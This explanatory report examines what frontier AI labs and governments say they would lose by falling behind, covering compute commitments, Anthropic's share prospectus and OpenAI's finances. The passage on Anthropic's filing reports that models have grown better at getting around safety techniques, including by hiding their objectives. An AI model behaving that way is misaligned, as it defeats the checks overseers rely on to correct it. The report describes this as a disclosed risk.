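# What AI Labs and Governments Say They Would Lose by Falling Behind

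## What falling behind means and who would bear the loss

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems, and the governments that back them, give four main reasons for not slowing down, each describing a loss that would follow if they fell behind. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the most sweeping one in September 2026, saying that if China were to pull ahead on AI, "nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). The companies talk about China too, but they also worry about their finances. They have promised to pay for years of computing power, and may not be able to if their customers leave for a better product.

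A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A lab falls behind when it has clearly weaker models, fewer customers or less computing power ("compute") than the leading rivals for long enough to matter. Nobody has defined how long that is, but it may be shorter than it used to be, since AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. A lab whose systems do more of this work than its rivals' could turn a small gap into a large one.

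The idea is even less precise for countries. A national lead can be measured in months, capability, compute or how widely people use the technology, and a country can be ahead on one measure and behind on another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claimed in a September 2026 essay that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) asked which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. Bauschard agreed that the United States cannot simply stop while China carries on, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger more than demonstrated it.

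### The four stated costs

A stated cost is a loss that a company or government says it would suffer, whether or not the claim is correct. In plain words, the four are these:

1. The company could go bankrupt. Its creditors, many of them suppliers of compute, would lose part of what it owes them, and its shareholders would probably lose everything.
2. Staff and shareholders could lose their money. This can happen without a bankruptcy, since a share is worth only what the next buyer will pay for it.
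3. The country could lose its lead. Its citizens would bear that loss, in security or in income.
4. Advanced AI could end up with someone who cares less about human welfare. Everyone would bear that one, including people who never bought a share or used the product. From it follows the less-careful-rival argument: a careful developer should stay at the front because a less careful one would otherwise take its place.

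One of these losses can happen without the others. If one American lab loses its customers to another, which then hires its researchers and takes over its data centres, the first lab's shareholders lose a fortune but the country loses very little. Competitive displacement, which means losing customers and income to a rival whose AI does the same job better or more cheaply, even benefits the customers. So when a chief executive warns that "we" must not fall behind, it matters who "we" includes.

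According to Axios, the labs could either slow down and risk falling behind or press ahead and risk a loss of control. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Many in the labs wanted outsiders to impose restraint on the whole field. One form of restraint is pacing, which limits how fast capabilities advance without stopping development.

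### How a frontier lab pays its way

A lab gets its money from investors and customers and spends most of it on compute. Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine because of its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and had $131 billion on hand. In November, Anthropic (2026) priced the 956 million new shares in its first public sale at $83 each, for a total of about $79 billion before fees.

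Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion, according to reported figures in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A lab whose costs exceed its revenue depends on investors to cover the gap, and investors can lose interest in a lab that falls behind sooner than its customers do.

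AI labs also have compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for chips, data centres or cloud capacity in future years, due in whole or part even if income disappoints. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, reached $900.9 billion by its filing of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, it would total about $68 billion. Anthropic's cash alone could cover the first year's payments, but even with the proceeds of the share sale it could not cover everything due by the end of 2030, so the company has to keep growing.

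Labs sign compute contracts far ahead because data centres take a year or two to build and capacity at short notice is expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter. Rijo reports that this spending and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations turned an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter into a loss of $567 million.

Amodei explained the danger of committing to too much compute in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic began the year with annualized revenue of about $10 billion, after growing roughly tenfold annually. At that pace, the rate would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later, so a lab that believed in the trend would order $1 trillion a year of compute. But if revenue then came in at $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.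 If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach only $250 billion, against a $1 trillion compute bill. A lab therefore buys less compute than it would need if its growth matched its hopes. But a lab that buys too little loses customers to competitors, Amodei said at a December 2025 conference, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*.

A lab therefore partly chooses its own risk of bankruptcy. A lab that falls behind with few spending commitments shrinks, but the same lab would go bankrupt if it had committed to spend a trillion dollars. Headline totals can also overstate what a lab must pay. Anthropic's contract for SpaceX's computing clusters costs $1.25 billion a month and could reach $45 billion by May 2029, but InterCapital, an investment firm, notes that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left, it would pay roughly $4 billion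 over the notice period.

### Why a weaker model can lose customers quickly

Most business customers pay by use, and moving to another lab's model can take little more than some software changes. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses paying this way, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of future income under contract. Its commitments to suppliers came to as much as $750 billion on the count Kahn used, roughly 70 times its contracted income.

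Amodei gave Patel a simplified example of a lab's accounts. The lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half to train new models and half to serve customers. Those customers pay $150 billion, so the lab makes $50 billion. If we extend his example so that a rival's better model wins over half the customers, revenue drops to $75 billion, the compute bill stays the same, and the lab loses $25 billion a year. Amodei pointed out that when demand falls short, the lab can use more of its compute for research and train stronger models. It can catch up this way for as long as somebody funds the loss.

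Amodei said that a lab that tried to save money by not training a successor model would have no demand, because it would fall behind. Patel guessed that the lab would make a profit for two months. Amodei did not dispute the figure, though he expects the growth in training costs to level off eventually.

How fast customers leave is less certain. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% from the first to the second quarter of 2026, but by only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to a period of weaker model quality relative to rivals, when users disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That may be right, but Astra came out only in September, too late to explain much of the quarter, and Mowshowitz also mentions complaints about data retention and a possible summer lull. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900% at the end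 of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. This evidence suggests that a few months of weaker models slowed Anthropic's growth, but that it kept its existing business.

### Four ways to fail, and who gets paid first

People often say "go under" for several quite different outcomes.

Bankruptcy is a court process for a company that cannot pay its debts. The company may close and sell what it owns, or keep running while the court reduces what it owes. A forced sale happens earlier, when the lab is short of money, has few alternatives, and accepts whatever a buyer will pay for the whole company. In a licence-and-hire deal, a larger company hires the lab's leading staff and pays to use its technology without buying the company, as Microsoft did with the start-up Inflection in 2024. What the remaining staff and shareholders receive depends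 on the terms of the deal. The lab may also survive as a smaller company that stops competing at the frontier and sells something narrower. Its shares may then be worth a fraction of their old price, though its suppliers get paid and most of its users notice nothing.

The order of payment decides who bears the loss. In a US bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets collect from those assets first. Next come the costs of the case and recent unpaid wages (up to a limit), followed by ordinary suppliers and other lenders. Shareholders divide anything left. Investors in private companies usually have a liquidation preference, which is a right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders when the company is sold or wound up. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, showed a liquidation-preference rank for Anthropic shares before the listing.

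In an invented example, investors have put $3 billion into a lab that has no debts. They hold 60% of the shares and have the right to be repaid first, while founders and staff hold the other 40%. If a buyer pays $2 billion, the investors take all of it, and founders and staff get nothing for their shares. If the buyer pays $5 billion, the investors get $3 billion, and founders and staff get $2 billion. At that price the right to be repaid first makes no difference, since 60% of $5 billion is also $3 billion. At higher prices the investors would normally give up that right and take their 60%.

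If the sale price falls 40%, from $5 billion to $3 billion, the investors still receive their $3 billion, and the staff receive nothing for their shares. Debt also reduces what ordinary shareholders receive. If the lab sells for $5 billion but owes $1 billion to a cloud company, $4 billion remains after the debt is paid. The investors still take $3 billion, which leaves the ordinary shareholders with $1 billion instead of $2 billion.

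Some AI labs' suppliers are also their investors. According to InterCapital, Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $25 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft is both an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of compute. If the lab failed, a supplier like that would lose money as both a creditor and a shareholder, which gives it a reason to relax its terms before the lab fails.

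Staff have no such second position. Labs pay them partly in shares or in options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price), which they usually earn over several years and often cannot sell freely while the company is private. An option becomes worthless if the share price falls below the fixed price. The event that wipes out the shares may also end the job, so staff could lose their salary and savings together. A public listing helps, because investors' preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones and anyone can see the price. But it does not immediately turn all the shares into cash. In Anthropic's offering, existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of stock, at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

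### Testing a stated cost

Anyone can claim that falling behind would be ruinous, so it helps to sort these claims by asking who makes them, to whom, what alternative they compare falling behind with, and what happened afterward.

The speaker and the audience matter equally when interpreting a warning about falling behind. A lab's chief executive usually owns shares in the lab, while a Treasury Secretary answers for a country. Bessent was speaking at an event hosted by Breitbart, a conservative news outlet (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) places the remark a few weeks before a planned meeting between the American and Chinese leaders. A share prospectus is written for investors, who can sue over a danger the company left out. Lawyers therefore tend to include every danger they can think of,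 so a risk that appears there need not be likely.

People usually don't say what alternative to racing they have in mind. Bessent did. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause." He was comparing a race with an American pause that China ignores. A slowdown that both countries kept to would be a different alternative, which his remark does not cover. For a lab, too, slowing down alone is different from slowing down along with its rivals.

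Claims about money are the easiest to check against what happened. Amodei warned in February that a lab could ruin itself by counting on tenfold growth. By the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rate was nearly seven times what it had been at the start of the year, and the company was solvent and still signing contracts. Bessent's claim has not been tested in this way, because China has not pulled ahead.

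## Anthropic's share prospectus: what a lab tells investors it could lose

Nobody can sue a Treasury Secretary for exaggerating the danger of losing to China, but investors can sue a company that misleads them when it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the dangers the company faces. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and amended it several times before trading began on 19 November.

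Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably want to know it before buying. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they show that they checked carefully.

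Warnings also protect the company that gives them. If Anthropic's shares collapse after a rival releases a better model, shareholders will struggle to argue that the company hid a risk its prospectus described at length. That helps explain why the risks fill about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Anthropic also wanted a good price for its shares, and some of its warnings could help it get one. A warning that its AI may soon speed up its own research, for example, describes a danger but may also encourage optimistic investors to buy. The numbers are better evidence than the general warnings, because Anthropic could be sued over a false figure for revenue or contracts, whereas a claim about what "could" happen is almost impossible to disprove.

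The warnings did not put investors off. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, and the company then sold the shares at $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, even though US share indexes hit seven-month lows that day, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Buyers may have thought the dangers unlikely or the possible gains large enough to make up for them, and some probably did not read the 94 pages.

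### Customers, computing power and staff

Anthropic's most concrete warning is about growth: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash that its compute commitments require. The company also told investors to expect its growth rate to decline over time. Kahn reports both statements, along with a warning that Anthropic might have to cut its prices. Lower prices would reduce revenue even if no customer left, while the compute bill would stay the same.

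Anthropic is trying to make its income more predictable by offering businesses a discount for signing multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel and that set a minimum spend. At the end of September, about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year, according to Rijo. These customers would be the natural candidates for such contracts, but they also have the most to gain from being free to switch while the best model changes every few months.

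Anthropic uses much more computing power to train new models than to serve customers. According to Kahn, in the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. The $9.7 billion, four fifths of the total, went towards staying at the frontier. Without that spending, the operating loss of $693 million would have been a profit of about $9 billion. But the profit would not last if Amodei is right that a lab which stops training new models soon has no customers.

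Compute at short notice is so expensive that Anthropic keeps signing multi-year deals. Its commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion in the original filing to $121.3 billion in the first amendment a week later. Mowshowitz expects the company to need still more compute.

In a commentary on the filing, Mowshowitz titled one section "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People". Nolan lists Amodei's reputation among the five risks that stood out. Losing researchers can be a cause or a result of falling behind. A listing weakens the incentive to stay that shares give staff, because those who can sell their shares for a fortune no longer need the job. If the share price then falls, a rival can attract those who stayed by offering shares that are still rising.

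### If AI does not learn to do the research

The strongest claim about falling behind concerns recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that this is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. If a rival had AI systems doing its research, Anthropic could hardly make up the difference by hiring a few hundred more people.

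But that is Mowshowitz's paraphrase, and most of the passages that reporters quoted from the filing concern the opposite danger, that AI-driven research will succeed and go wrong. Nolan quotes Anthropic as saying that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A model with the wrong aims could therefore damage the work meant to detect such aims. Anthropic also said that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

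In the November amendments, Anthropic discussed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". On 2 November the company told investors that it might "imminently" meet this threshold, and on 10 November it said that it had. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones.

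*Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, covers two further additions. Anthropic admitted it had once failed to notice a large speed-up in its own research until after it happened, and said this could happen again. It also said it does not intend to let its AI model, Claude, design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. It was considering a policy change to keep people in control.

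If Mowshowitz's reading is right, the two positions could conflict. Human oversight takes time, and a rival without it might move faster. Anthropic would then have to give up some oversight or some of its competitive position, although it has told investors that both matter. The conflict may never arise, because a lab that understands what its AI researchers are doing may also waste less compute on their mistakes. But investors should not assume that Anthropic would always choose the faster option, since the company has told them otherwise.

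### Safety choices that reduce income

Anthropic has already risked sales with one choice of this kind. It refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In response, President Trump announced in February 2026 that he had ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company challenged in court. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

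According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends. Customers might delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Despite any such losses, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from about $4.7 billion at the start of the year to $17.0 billion in the third quarter. A company growing that fast can afford to lose a large customer on principle, which would be harder for a lab with flat sales.

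Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. One heading in the commentary is "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits", but Mowshowitz's overall impression is of a company that wants to claim a grand mission and sound as normal as possible. Anthropic did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, but these warnings are not a promise to give up revenue to prevent such harm. Mowshowitz reads the company as willing to have outside evaluators work inside it but unwilling to slow down alone.

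The law would allow Anthropic to do more. Because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the 2022 sale of Twitter to Elon Musk to explain the difference to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders, because it was so far above what their advisers said the company was worth. A public benefit charter is meant to keep directors from being forced into such a sale, he said. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's board could delay a profitable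 model because it was dangerous, and defend the decision as a fair balance between the three interests.

But the board does not have to. Experts told Ortutay that the structure gives the company wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue directors for striking the balance badly. Someone who loses a job to AI, or suffers from its misuse, cannot bring such a case. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

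Ordinary shareholders have little say. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees can jointly overrule the trust, and he sees it more as a sound way to govern a company than as a safety body.

New shareholders therefore cannot elect a board that would race harder. They can sell their shares, which would lower the price and reduce the value of staff equity. But most of the pressure on Anthropic to keep up comes from customers who can leave and suppliers who expect payment.

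### Anthropic's finances, checked against the filing

Two days after the original filing, Mowshowitz estimated Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, and its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The first amendment to the filing reported revenue of $16.96 billion, up 47%. It also listed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure, a total the October version had left blank. That was about $95 billion more than Mowshowitz had estimated.

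Mowshowitz also called Anthropic profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and separately reported an operating margin of 11% for the third quarter. That adjusted margin excludes some costs. With all costs included, the quarter ended in the $567 million operating loss, though Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion without its charge for matching donations. Whether the company is profitable therefore depends on what one counts, and either result is small relative to its revenue.

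Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly five times its revenue for the period. This is the biggest loss in the accounts but the least worrying, because no money left the company. Mowshowitz explains that it came from notes, a form of debt that investors could turn into shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss.

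On Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had used up only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised since its founding, which is very little for a company with $900.9 billion of commitments. The danger lies in its future bills, some of which are avoidable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the earlier $895.4 billion total depends on contractual conditions or comes with a right to terminate. The remaining $681.6 billion is still ten years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

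### How buying too much compute can bankrupt a lab

Amodei had been describing this danger for months before the filing. At a conference in December 2025, he said companies faced a "real dilemma" in investing in data centres without knowing how fast AI income would grow. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reports that he suggested some companies were taking on too much risk. He said Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten (EconoTimes reports the figure).

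Amodei repeated the warning in his February 2026 interview with Patel. He also thought it about as likely as not that AI would match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and Patel could not see why anyone who believed that would hold back on data centres.

Amodei said he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure about when people would pay for it. Trillions of dollars in revenue might take one or two years to follow, or conceivably five. Contracts for computing power also last for years, so an order for $1 trillion a year commits a lab to about $5 trillion. If a lab bought computing power expecting the technology in mid-2027 and it arrived in mid-2028, he said, the lab would go bankrupt.

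Patel objected that a lab could use such AI for AI research, so a competitor that bought $1 trillion of compute would pull ahead of one that bought $300 billion. Amodei agreed that the competitor would gain something, but said it might go bankrupt first. He also argued that each extra dollar of research compute brings less improvement than the last. That argument is weaker if AI-driven research makes progress compound, and by November Anthropic was telling investors that it expected AI to accelerate its progress dramatically. Compounding progress would mean that a lab falls further behind by buying less compute, although buying more could still bankrupt it.

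Amodei was also promoting his own company. He said that some competitors had not "written down the spreadsheet" and did not understand the risks they were taking. He said that Anthropic had thought carefully and would get into financial trouble only if things went "pretty badly". Anthropic's later contracts do fit his description of a lab that buys hundreds of billions of dollars of compute rather than trillions.

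A lab can fail while it grows. In an invented example, a lab has $50 billion in annual revenue and expects that to triple, so it commits to spending $100 billion on computing next year. To keep the sums simple, it has no other costs. The last column of the table shows the result if the lab also has $30 billion in cash.

| Growth in revenue | Revenue next year | After the $100 billion bill | With a $30 billion reserve |
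|---|---|---|---|
| Triples, as expected | $150 billion | $50 billion left | $80 billion left |
| Doubles | $100 billion | Nothing left | $30 billion left |
| Grows 45% | $72.5 billion | $27.5 billion short | $2.5 billion left |
| No growth | $50 billion | $50 billion short | $20 billion short |

In most industries a company that doubled its sales in a year would celebrate. This one can only just pay for its computing. If it grows 45%, it cannot pay at all without new money, and investors who expected it to triple may not want to provide any. (Anthropic grew slightly faster than that in a single quarter. Four such quarters in a row would more than quadruple its revenue.)

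The reserve covers the lab's shortfall in the 45% case, but only for a year. If the contract requires another $100 billion the following year, the lab has $2.5 billion left and its revenue must grow by 34%, to $97.5 billion. With a reserve of $60 billion, it would enter the second year with $32.5 billion and could pay its bill even if revenue fell by 7%. A large reserve gives the lab time to train a better model, renegotiate with its suppliers or find a buyer.

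If the lab had committed to only $60 billion of compute, it would have $12.5 billion to spare at 45% growth. But its original plan implied that each dollar of compute supports $1.50 of sales, so $60 billion of compute would support $90 billion of sales. If demand tripled to $150 billion, the lab would have to turn away $60 billion of business, much of which would go to rivals. A lab that fears falling behind therefore has a reason to place the larger order, even though a disappointing year would then ruin it.

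Anthropic is in a safer position than the invented lab because its reserve is large compared with its bills. Its $131 billion of cash and about $79 billion from the share sale come to $210 billion before fees, not counting a separate $26 billion placement that EconoTimes says the company planned alongside the offering. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, it would add about $288 billion, for a total of $498 billion. Compute and other commitments would take $451.6 billion of that, leaving roughly $11 billion a year for everything else. Anthropic's other costs ran at close to $10 billion a year in the first half of 2026, so on these rough figures it could cover its costs for about four years without growing.

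Anthropic could not survive losing half its customers for that long. Its revenue until the end of 2030 would be about $144 billion, and even after using its whole reserve it would be about $98 billion short before paying any salaries. It could close part of the gap by cancelling contracts that allow it, selling spare computing power or raising more money, though its suppliers and investors would see the shortfall coming years ahead. A rival with a better model could take those customers, but Anthropic would owe this much because of contracts it chose to sign.

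## OpenAI: spending commitments and the question of a public rescue

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, bet on computing power earlier than Anthropic did, and with less revenue to support the spending. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, roughly 13 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

Most of the total came from deals that OpenAI announced in the autumn of 2025. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz added up its commitments to seven suppliers for 2025 to 2035 and got $1.15 trillion. In his model, which he warned was "just a guess", yearly spending on compute rises from $6 billion in 2025 to $295 billion in 2030.

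Altman explained the reasoning in a post on X. He thought OpenAI was more likely to have too little computing power than too much, and that having too little would hurt it more. The company was already limiting how much customers could use its products. Amodei saw the same two dangers but worried more about buying too much.

OpenAI has since given investors smaller figures, though they cover fewer years. In February 2026 it said it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July presentation put computing power and infrastructure at about $856 billion (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Stan warns that the two categories may not match, so part of the increase could come from different definitions. A third figure, also from July, is more than $665 billion of chip and data centre commitments (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises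 $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). This is probably the best guide to what OpenAI would owe if sales disappointed, because contracts are harder to abandon than plans.

### Income, losses and the missing prospectus

The July presentation forecast that revenue would grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year. It also expected OpenAI to spend $278 billion more than it took in over that period, down from the gap of about $305 billion expected in May, even though the planned computing bill had grown. Stan attributes the smaller gap to partners financing much of the construction. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI had no debt and had spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment in a quarter. Other companies borrow the money and build, and OpenAI promises to pay them later.

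These numbers are less reliable than Anthropic's, because OpenAI has not published a prospectus and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from presentations shown to journalists. The company filed a confidential draft prospectus in June, when its valuation was $852 billion (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Reports emerged later that month that it might wait until 2027 to list, in the hope of a $1 trillion valuation. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing. He gave a different reason, though both may be true, saying that this was an "ill-advised moment" because of the work still to do on safety (Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

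AI stocks fell in October 2026 after a report that OpenAI was telling prospective backers its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion. Investors had been working with a figure of $68 billion. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, explains that the larger figure included sales made through partners, to make it comparable with Anthropic's. Even by the smaller figure, OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 77% in the third quarter, as much as its plan requires in a year.

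OpenAI's fundraising has gone less smoothly since the spring. In February it announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026), and other investors brought the round to $122 billion in March. In September it sought at least $30 billion more at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value*, 2026). By late October it had cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and sources were calling the round an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing (Dina, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, 2026). By 12 November it had raised $15 billion (24/7 Wall St., *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). A company that can raise that much at that valuation is not close to failing, but OpenAI raised half of the minimum it sought in September.

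### The code red of December 2025

Google released its Gemini 3 model in November 2025 to very good reviews. Altman had already warned staff that Google's progress might cause OpenAI temporary economic trouble. On 1 December he sent a memo declaring a "code red", three years after Google declared one over ChatGPT.

Altman told staff that this was a critical time for ChatGPT. He wanted it to be faster, more reliable, better at adapting to each user and able to answer a wider range of questions. He moved people between teams and set up a daily call for those in charge of the work. To focus on these improvements, OpenAI put off advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and Pulse, an assistant that prepares a personal briefing each morning.

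Advertising and shopping were among the most obvious ways to earn money from the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for free. Altman delayed both to protect the product, even though OpenAI had just promised to spend $1.4 trillion. He evidently thought OpenAI would lose more if users left for Google than if it put off advertising for a few months.

The emergency was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and Altman said that Gemini 3 had hurt the company less than he had feared. By February OpenAI was testing advertisements in the United States.

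The slowdown came afterwards, and Anthropic gained more from it than Google did. OpenAI reportedly missed some of its internal targets for revenue and users, though its finance chief, Sarah Friar, responded that the company was seeing a "vertical wall of demand" (The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*). In late May, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI for the first time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later acknowledged a slow first half of the year. According to Deutscher, growth picked up after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June, with help from the company's coding and office products.

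OpenAI lost ground for about half a year, and midway through that period investors put $122 billion into the company. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lab fails as soon as it falls behind. But much of the money came from Amazon and Nvidia, which sell computing power and chips to OpenAI and so had their own reasons to keep it growing. A smaller lab without such suppliers might have fared much worse that spring.

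### The dispute over a government backstop

Friar had set off a political row a month before the code red. At a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November 2025, she described how OpenAI hoped to finance its chips with help from banks, private equity and perhaps the government. She mentioned a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would make lenders willing to lend more at lower interest rates. Lowering the rate on $100 billion of debt by one percentage point saves $1 billion a year. But taxpayers would have to pay the lenders if OpenAI could not.

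Friar retracted the remark within hours. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure, and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point that the public and private sectors both had a role in building up American industry.

Altman went further the next day, writing that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote, adding that other companies would go on serving customers and the economy would be fine.

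David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said at least five major American companies were building frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. He also acknowledged that nobody had really been asking for a bailout.

But OpenAI had been asking for other kinds of public help. Nine days before Friar spoke, it had written to the White House asking it to extend a tax credit for chip factories to data centres and the makers of AI servers. It had also suggested loans and loan guarantees for companies that make grid equipment. Altman said in his post that OpenAI had discussed guarantees for chip factories, which he considered a separate matter. Helping a factory that any lab could buy from is different from guaranteeing one lab's debts, but OpenAI would have gained from both.

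In the end Nvidia, a supplier, offered the support. By July 2026 it was reportedly considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, along with $350 billion of chip financing. Critics called the arrangement circular because Nvidia would be helping a customer buy Nvidia's chips (Constantin's *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (2026)). In August Nvidia agreed to spend up to $105 billion to support the campus, where the first 800 megawatts should be running by 2028 (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026)). Nvidia's shareholders, rather than taxpayers, bear the risk on that money, and those shareholders include many people with pensions and index funds.

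### How one lab's failure could spread

If OpenAI stopped paying, the cloud companies would be hurt first. They have borrowed money to build data centres, relying on OpenAI's contracts, and would still owe their lenders. They would also cancel orders for chips.

In an invented example that ignores running costs, a developer builds a data centre for $10 billion, borrowing $8 billion of it. A lab pays $1.5 billion a year in rent, and the developer uses $1.2 billion of that to pay its lenders. If the lab fails and a rival moves in at a 20% discount, the rent just covers the debt payments and leaves the developer with nothing. If the best offer is half the old rent, the lenders are $450 million a year short. A chip maker that had guaranteed the full rent would then have to pay $750 million a year, just when its own sales were falling.

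How far the damage spreads therefore depends on why the lab failed. A rival that took its customers with a better model will want the data centre to serve them, but nobody will want it if demand for AI everywhere was lower than the labs had planned for.

The falls in share prices on 8 October 2026, when the lower revenue figure came out, roughly show which companies investors think are exposed. The table lists the falls Wheatley reports beside the commitments Tunguz counted in 2025. Some of the commitments are estimates because the companies announced gigawatts rather than dollar amounts.

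| Supplier | OpenAI's commitment, as counted in 2025 | Share price on 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $350 billion | Down 4% |
| Oracle | $300 billion | Down 5.5% |
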